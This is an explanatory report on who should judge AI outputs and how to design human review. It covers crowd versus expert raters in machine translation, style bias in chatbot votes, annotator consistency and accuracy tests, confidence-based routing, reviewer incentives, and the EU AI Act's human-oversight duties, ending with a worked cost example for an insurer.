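The testers who doubted OpenAI's update knew the company's rules for its models, while most of the users who rated replies could say only which ones they liked. A developer has to decide who should judge each kind of answer. Machine translation researchers have faced this decision for longer and have compared amateurs and professionals on the same texts.

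### Crowd workers and professional translators

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly contest between translation systems. From 2015 to 2023, many of its quality scores came mostly from non-experts, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025).

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the 2020 contest. It used ten translations of an English–German test set and ten of a Chinese–English one, some by people and some by machines. Professional translators, who didn't know which were which, marked at most five errors in each segment. The penalty was generally five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on a simpler scale from 0 to 6.

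| Average rating out of 6 | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English–German: best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English–German: best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese–English: best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese–English: best machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |

The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation with both methods. The crowd workers barely distinguished between the two. Their Chinese–English averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and a machine translation had the highest.

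The crowd did much better on English–German than on Chinese–English. Based on the published rankings, the rank correlation between the crowd's order and the professionals' order is about 0.94 for the ten English–German translations (1 would mean the same order) and about 0.34 for Chinese–English. Each segment got one crowd rating but three professional ones, so noise may explain part of the gap.

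The original WMT contest ratings matched the professionals' error scores poorly for German and went in the opposite direction for Chinese. Lack of expertise can't explain all of this, because the original English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators. The contest also had fewer than one usable rating per segment.

One of the German translations was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that they prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. If so, crowd workers share a bias that more ratings wouldn't remove. But the contest's mix of researchers and translators ranked the same translation last, so the bias may not be limited to amateurs.

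A later comparison suggests that time matters as well as training. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had two new groups rate English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators using WMT's method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
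| Professional translators using a more detailed method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators had proven their English but didn't need a degree or experience in translation, and they still marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes the raters WMT used that year as experts, so hiring people described that way is not enough. The extra marks may not all be real errors, but the slower groups also separated the translation sources better. On overall scores, WMT's ratings left seven of the eight sources statistically tied, while the professionals' ratings sorted the eight into seven groups.

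Machines have also improved since 2020. In the 2024 data, the professionals' error scores put two machine systems slightly ahead of the human translation.

WMT still relies on human evaluation, which its *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) called more reliable than automatic scoring. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate nearly every system in that year's contest and to show raters several translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with professional translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. It also reduced the average gap between different raters' scores from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale.

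### Public votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) supplied data for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models. It ranks chatbots by the votes of its visitors, who compare two models without knowing which ones they are.

The site's 2024 post *Does Style Matter?* examined how much style sways these votes by adding each reply's length and use of headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model behind the ranking. Longer replies tended to win, and formatting had a smaller effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

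The operators responded by publishing the adjusted ranking, which later became the default. They cautioned that longer replies may be better, in which case the adjustment discounts some real quality along with the padding.

Style became an issue again in April 2025, when Meta entered the LMArena leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, but the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the matchups so that people could judge for themselves.

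Adjusting for length helps only with the cues that someone thought to measure. It doesn't help a voter tell whether a reply about capital gains tax is right.

### Three roles for an annotator

The purpose of the votes determines whether it matters that they follow style. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can stand in for the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if there is no correct answer.

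| Role | Whom to choose | Does agreement between annotators matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the field | Yes | Is this dose of medication correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? |
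| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? |

Developers have used annotators in different roles, often without saying so. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they screened for annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Recruiting a representative sample makes no sense if the designers then remove the people who disagree with them.

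The authority role is the hardest to defend, since the company hires the annotators, writes the questions and can ignore the results. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then leave them to decide independently. The comparison holds only if the company commits to accepting the annotators' answers, and resembling the population doesn't by itself give annotators authority over a chatbot.

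Lay raters are the right choice for questions about taste, clarity and their own values. A reader with no medical training is a better judge than a doctor of whether an explanation is clear to such readers, because the doctor may not notice an undefined term. Lay raters' votes shouldn't be used as evidence about medicine, law, code or other specialist facts unless the raters can look up the claim, as people without a background in aviation did with a flight manual.

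Many answers need both kinds of judgment. If a tenant asks whether they can leave a lease early, any literate adult can judge whether the reply is clear and kind, but not whether the notice period is correct. If annotators only vote for the better answer overall, a pleasant tone can make up for a wrong notice period. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately, with different annotators where necessary, and cites evidence that separate ratings work better than a single overall one.

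Even on questions of values, making people pick the best answer can hide that they find more than one acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each chatbot answer was acceptable, instead of which was best. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, judged by three people. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. For example, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963.

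More than one answer had majority support for 79% of prompts. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, the figure would still have been about 80%. The study is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79% isn't evidence that they agree on which ones.

### The limits of hiring experts

Replacing lay raters with doctors doesn't guarantee consistent ratings of medical answers, because doctors can also disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually consider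 anything below 0.40 poor.

The largest disagreement was over whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy, so the average of their scores doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

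The designers could settle that dispute by writing a rule, since whether a chatbot must identify itself is a matter of policy. In Coyne's terms, the psychiatrists would then be standing in for the designers. The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely on how a chatbot should respond to someone who is suicidal, and that question would be harder to settle because nobody can tell from the text alone what the person would do next.

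The study included no lay raters, so it doesn't show that they would have done better. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different backgrounds. The correlations may be low partly because the responses from the four well-known models were of similar quality. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists' scores were typically only about half a point from their average.

Cost is another objection to relying on experts. At their median speed, Popov and colleagues' translators would have needed about 420 hours to rate the study's 3,976 translated segments, all in one language pair. At the speed of WMT's raters, the work would have taken 38 hours. An AI evaluator may be cheaper. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports one that finds translation errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Developers still need expert labels to establish that such an evaluator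 works and to check whether it misses the same errors as the model they are training.

Each expert is also qualified in only a few areas. WMT's 2026 contest lists 23 translation directions, including English into Ligurian and into Northern Sámi, and a translator qualified for one of them is a non-expert in most of the others. Chatbot users ask about far more than 23 subjects. A tax lawyer who rates answers about tenancy law or kidney disease may do so with a professional's confidence but little relevant knowledge.

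### Annotators who contradict themselves

A developer who can't find experts for everything might at least keep the annotators who answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in some annotators' ratings. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harm.

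The paper reports that filtering out such annotators reversed 18.6% of the harm judgments, but that figure may combine two separate results. According to the appendix, the judgments changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for another 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Together, that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

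The judgments about these prompts were also unusually easy to reverse. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), who collected the ratings for *PluriHarms*, deliberately chose borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle of their harm scale. The filtering analysis used a rating of 50 out of 100 as the dividing line, so a small shift in the average is enough to reverse many judgments. Judgments about ordinary training data, which has more clear-cut cases, would probably change less.

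The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. This could partly explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

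Repeating items is a more direct check of an annotator's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each person's items should be repeats, with 15–20 repeats per person, each at least 20 items after the original. This would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't replace the check with a questionnaire about those traits.

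Repeats can reveal people who answer at random. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass perfectly.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often measure how much annotators agree, because this requires no answer key. Coyne considers it a suitable check when annotators provide evidence about facts. It is a weak one. If two annotators each judge a proportion p of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree in

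p² + (1 − p)²

of cases. When both are right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time. When both are right only 20% of the time, they also agree 68% of the time.

Low agreement doesn't prove that ratings are useless either. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of Freitag and colleagues' translators was about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 is perfect. The translators' average ratings still ranked the systems much as a separate group of professionals did with a different scale. Agreement across groups and methods is somewhat better evidence than agreement within one group, but the professionals could still have shared a bias.

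### A test with known answers

To measure annotators' accuracy, a developer needs test items with known answers. The items should come from the subjects the annotators will work on, and specialists should settle the answers in advance. This is a good use of scarce experts, because a developer can use a few hundred of their judgments to decide which annotators to trust with many thousands more.

Some of the wrong answers in the test should be fluent, since obvious nonsense only screens out people who aren't reading. The best source is real model errors that earlier annotators approved. The polished answer should be wrong in some pairs and right in others, so that an annotator can't pass by always choosing the plainer one.

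The developer should score annotators separately on right and wrong answers, because if 90% of the test answers are right, someone who approves everything scores 90% overall. The two scores are the damage rate (the share of right answers rejected) and the rate of endorsement errors (the share of wrong answers approved). Both may differ greatly between subjects, so the developer should measure them for each subject.

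The number of items needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an error rate p and a 95% margin of error m, it is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Estimating a damage rate of 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 right answers (3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004). If annotators approve 40% of wrong answers, estimating that rate to within five points takes about 370 wrong answers. The total is about 830 items per subject, so four subjects would take about 110 hours at two minutes per item.

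Few developers would put every annotator through that test. They could divide the items among a group of annotators recruited in the same way and estimate the group's error rates. The margins of error would be somewhat wider, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and the developers would learn little about any individual annotator.

A shorter test can screen individuals. An annotator who is shown 59 right answers and accepts them all very probably has a damage rate below 5%, because someone with a rate of exactly 5% would do this only about one time in 20. But the test is harsh, since an annotator with a damage rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time.

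Annotators should also be able to answer "cannot judge". Suppose someone knows enough to judge 60 of 100 comparisons and gets 95% of those right. On the other 40, they go by style and get 40% right. If they have to answer all 100, they get 73% right. If they decline the 40 they can't judge, 95% of the labels they give are right, and specialists have only those 40 to look at.

Letting annotators answer "cannot judge" works only if they can tell when they don't know. The freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after researching them online, so they might not have declined many. During the test, the developer can ask for a best guess after each "cannot judge". If an annotator's guesses are as accurate as their other answers, they are declining too often. Declining also has to pay as much as answering, or people will guess.

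Another check is whether annotators make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter most because training amplifies whatever the majority prefers. If 11 people judge the same items and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 8% of items if their mistakes were independent and the items equally difficult, but on 30% if they all made the same mistakes. When the majority is wrong on well over 8%, hiring more of the same people won't solve the problem. The items that most people got wrong often reveal the cause, such as an unfamiliar term in the right answer.

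With these results, the developer can send each question to people who have shown they can answer it. Lay raters might judge the tone and clarity of a reply about a lease while a housing lawyer checks the notice period. For code, automated tests can do much of the checking, and programmers can judge what the tests miss. The answer key needs new items as models improve, because annotators who could spot last year's errors may not notice this year's. If nobody available passes the test in a subject, the developer is better off leaving that subject out of the preference data than training on votes that mostly reflect style.

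## Designing the review step

A bank, hospital or school that uses AI has to decide who checks the output and what the reviewer may do with it. Either choice can change the correction and damage rates.

### Whether to review at all

Review is easiest to justify when checking is quick. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the case for a tool depends on how the cost of checking an output compares with the cost of producing it. When an AI copies a date from a contract, a clerk can check it against the original in seconds, so the tool saves money even if someone checks every date. But checking whether an AI was right to approve a loan takes nearly as long as deciding on the loan, so the firm either does the work twice or gets a superficial check.

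Giving a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI is sometimes better than having a person review the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Their performance did improve when they were given background information that the AI lacked.

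The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist's opinion and an AI's prediction both rest on the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should rarely assign a case to a radiologist with AI help.

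### Which outputs to send to a person

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests automating the decisions an AI is confident about and giving people the harder ones. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test this before deployment. The researchers had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Reaching a target of 76% would require clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

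If s is the share of outputs sent to review, p is the AI's accuracy on the rest and v is the share of reviewed outputs that end up right, then

accuracy of the whole system = (1 − s)p + s·v

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a firm sends the 30% of outputs with the lowest confidence to reviewers. The AI is right on 90% of the other outputs, which gives 63 right answers per 100. Without review, it would also have been right on 17 of the remaining 30. Reviewers have to get more than 17 of those 30 right (57%) to improve on no review, and 22 (73%) to raise overall accuracy to 85%.

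The method, called READY, calculates the weakest review performance that would still meet the target. An organization can then check whether its reviewers achieve it. Their record on ordinary cases is a poor guide, because the AI sends them unusually hard ones.

READY also requires a final test on cases not used to choose the confidence level. The lower end of the margin of error has to meet the target, so a system tested on 500 cases would have to score about 88% to show that it reaches 85%. In the medical example, the researchers assumed the clinicians' success rate, so the 39.2% and 29.6% figures hold only if real clinicians do as well.

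Routing by confidence misses the AI's confident errors, which is one reason rules for choosing between lay people's answers and an AI's gained so little. An organization can partly make up for this by also checking some outputs the AI didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance program. If the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

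### Whether reviewers may edit or only flag

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a non-expert reviewer flags half of its wrong outputs and a tenth of its right ones. Out of every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would flag 50 wrong ones and 90 right ones. If the reviewer edits these, repairing 40% of the wrong ones and breaking half of the right ones, accuracy falls to 87.5%. If the reviewer instead passes all 140 to a specialist who repairs 80% of the wrong ones and breaks 2% of the right ones, accuracy rises to about 94%, and the specialist reads 140 outputs instead of 1,000.

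Flagging has drawbacks too. Each flagged output has to wait for a specialist, who may start to skim after finding that 90 of 140 flags are false alarms. The 50 errors the non-expert missed still go out. Editing is the better choice when reviewers know the subject, as with the doctors who improved AI drafts about end-of-life care. Another option is to let reviewers edit the tone of a reply but only flag doubtful facts.

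### Whether reviewers judge before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer before giving their own may copy its mistakes. But asking them to answer first didn't help in the heart-sound trial, where they could change their answers after seeing the AI's.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping the judgments separate throughout. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer stands, and if not, a second person decides.

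The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets tested, which included skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest predictions, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree independently chose it 71% of the time.

That comparison is with AI advice, not with the AI working alone. For questions with two possible answers, the tree corrects an AI error only if both people are right, and loses a right answer only if both are wrong. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the other and of the AI, then

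c = p² and d = (1 − p)²

The tree therefore beats the AI alone only if p²/(1 − p)² is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy.

| Accuracy of each person | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers lost (d) | Tree beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 99% |

Real results are likely to be worse because people and AIs often make the same mistakes. In the ten datasets, the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. Going by the published averages, the tree corrected wrong AI answers in about 6% of all cases and overturned right ones in about another 6%, so it would have been roughly as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 77% of the time. Ordinary AI advice would have been a few percentage points less accurate.

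The tree is a poor choice for people who know little about the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

An organization with few experts could reserve them for the second judgment. When the first person was a weak performer, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice with a strong second person, and about a point less accurate with a weak one. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgments that people had made separately. In a working system, the second person would know that the first had disagreed with the AI, which might change how they decide.

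### Keeping reviewers attentive

Better AI gives reviewers less reason to pay attention. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at math to interview. The right answers were based on the applicants' scores on an international skills test. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and the first 12 applications were practice with feedback.

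Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application and followed the AI's advice more often than those with the 75%-accurate AI. They also did worse on a score that combined their decisions with their confidence, though the difference on decisions alone wasn't statistically significant.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. So recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as the AI alone, while those with the better AI were about 11 percentage points less accurate than that AI alone.

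Inattention can't explain those 11 points, because a recruiter who approved everything the AI recommended would have been right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but it assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer, which was far from true of these recruiters. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people work less hard with a better AI, but weak evidence that an employer should give them a worse one.

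Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, since the p-value was just below 0.05. The instructions differed in wording as well as numbers, describing the better AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some".

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of keeping reviewers attentive. As errors become rarer, an employer has to pay reviewers more to make careful inspection worthwhile for them.

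For example, suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the employer pays the reviewer a fee for each output that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the fee by ten percentage points, so the fee has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the fee has to be at least $100, and the employer pays it for nearly every output.

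*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes a payment scheme called sentinel auditing and proves that it can sustain some effort at a finite cost, however accurate the AI is.

An employer can make the reward independent of the AI's accuracy by planting errors. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a $20 bonus for each one caught makes $1 of effort per output worthwhile. The bonuses cost about $1 per output on average, even if the AI itself is almost never wrong. The employer would have to deduct money for false alarms, or reviewers would flag everything. It would also have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

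Paying for attention helps only if the reviewers can recognize an error when they look for one.

### Whether to label the output as AI-made

Knowing that an AI produced something can change how people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A randomly assigned label attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI.

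When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own grades were 1.59 points away from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.39 when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, teachers' beliefs about its source made no significant difference.

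The teachers knew how to grade and could easily work out the right grade from the list, so lack of knowledge can't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent. This explanation is uncertain, partly because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after grading and partly because the paper is inconsistent about whether the AI label raised or lowered those ratings.

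Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the results show how a label affects teachers' correction of errors but not whether it leads them to change correct grades to wrong ones. If people are also less willing to change a correct grade when it comes from an AI, the label could reduce the number of errors teachers introduce.

Hiding the label would stop reviewers from using what they know about the AI's typical mistakes. A school could instead tell teachers how the AI tends to go wrong, for example that 40 of its last 500 grades were too low and 10 were too high. The experiment didn't test this, but it would give teachers a reason to look harder at low grades.

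### Who may override the AI

The bail and car-parts results are a reason to base override rights on a person's record with a particular kind of decision rather than on job title. A good record with one AI may not carry over to another, however. In the recruiter experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI, but worse with the 85% AI or the perfect one. The experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgment, which helped only when the AI was weak enough.

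Familiarity with technology isn't a safe qualification for reviewers either. The AI label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents these groups as the least likely to challenge the AI. However, the differences between groups are uncertain because some margins of error overlap.

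An organization can build a record of whether reviewers improve the AI's output before letting them change it. For a few months, reviewers note what they would change while the output goes out as it is, and specialists later judge which version was better. This is suitable only where the AI is already safe enough to run without review. The organization should repeat the test when it adopts a new model.

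### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on both the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The law firm DLA Piper explains that Article 26 requires organizations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

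These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The regulation also softens a separate duty, so organizations now have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it.

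The competence requirement fits the evidence that knowledge often raises the correction rate. But Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, and it doesn't require anyone to show that their decisions improve on the system's. It names automation bias but has no matching warning about overriding correct output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias. A hospital could appoint trained doctors with full authority to override an AI, as Article 26 requires, and still get worse diagnoses than the AI would have given alone.

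Wharton warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. Adding explanations to the AI's output doesn't reliably solve this. A Stanford analysis cited in Tech Policy Press found that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

### What average accuracy leaves out

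Human review can also be defended on grounds of accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible, while an algorithm can't. This is a good reason to have a named person in charge, but not necessarily to have someone edit each output. A manager can answer for a system's results and have the power to switch it off, whereas a clerk who approves 500 decisions a day has little control over what happens, despite being easy to blame.

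People affected by a decision also need a way to contest it. Someone whose loan application an AI rejects may know that it confused them with another person. An appeal gives a reviewer this kind of information, and the reviewer then has an advantage over the AI. But appeals catch only some errors, because hardly anyone appeals a mistake in their favor and some people don't know they can appeal.

Rare, severe failures are the best reason to accept some loss of accuracy. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the AI Act generally forbids acting on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, though it allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they let through 4% of false matches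 and reject 19% of true ones. If more than about 83% of matches are true, requiring both confirmations is less accurate than acting on every match. The requirement may still be the right policy, because a false match can lead to an accusation against an innocent person.

READY lets an organization set a separate limit for such failures, for example on the chance of a particular severe event. These failures are hard to measure. If one output in 1,000 contains a severe error, a test of 500 outputs will include no severe errors about 61% of the time.

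### A pilot with three versions of each output

An organization can test whether a review step helps by comparing the same outputs before and after review. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts replies to customers' questions about home insurance. The insurer takes 1,000 recent drafts and keeps an unchanged copy of each, then has general office staff review a second copy and claims specialists review a third. Ten people in each group review 100 drafts apiece, so that the result doesn't depend on one or two reviewers.

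Other specialists then grade each version as right or wrong without knowing where it came from. Ideally, they should come from outside the insurer, because colleagues of the expert reviewers might make the same mistakes as those reviewers. Versions with identical text need only one grade, which saves money and prevents the same reply from getting different grades.

Before the pilot, the insurer defines a severe error, such as telling a customer that a policy covers a flooded house when it doesn't. Only four of the 1,000 drafts contain one, too few to test the reviewers. The insurer therefore mixes in 50 more drafts with severe errors, taken from past cases where possible, and leaves them out of the accuracy figures. Reviewers may be more alert in the pilot than in normal work because errors are more common.

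The insurer also fixes the rule for its decision in advance:

1. Reject any kind of review that increases severe errors.
2. Of the remaining options, including no review, choose the one with the lowest total cost of ordinary errors, severe errors and reviewers' time.
3. If the chosen review lowers accuracy and wins only because it prevents severe errors, stop the reviewers from editing. Let them flag suspected severe errors for a specialist, and test that version before adopting it.

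Suppose the office staff catch 30 of the 50 added errors, the specialists catch 45, and neither group introduces a new severe error. An ordinary error costs the insurer $20 and a severe one $5,000. Review by office staff costs $3 per draft, and review by specialists costs $12.

| Per 1,000 drafts | No review | Office staff | Claims specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 0 | 25 | 60 |
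| Right drafts spoiled | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| Right at the end | 900 | 880 | 940 |
| Severe errors left (estimated) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost of errors | $21,920 | $10,368 | $3,192 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Total cost | $21,920 | $13,368 | $15,192 |

Review by the office staff lowers accuracy by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, or somewhat more if reviewers differ greatly in skill. It is still the cheapest option because it prevents more than half the severe errors. Under the third part of the rule, the insurer should stop the staff from editing and test whether they can flag severe errors without spoiling 45 good replies.

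The estimated rate of severe errors is four per 1,000 drafts, but the true rate could be anywhere from about one to ten. Review by office staff costs less than no review if the rate is above about 1.1 per 1,000, and review by specialists is cheapest above about 5.2. The insurer should therefore search more past replies for severe errors before choosing either group. It should also keep counting the severe errors that reviewers introduce, because finding none in 1,000 drafts is still consistent with a rate of up to three per 1,000.
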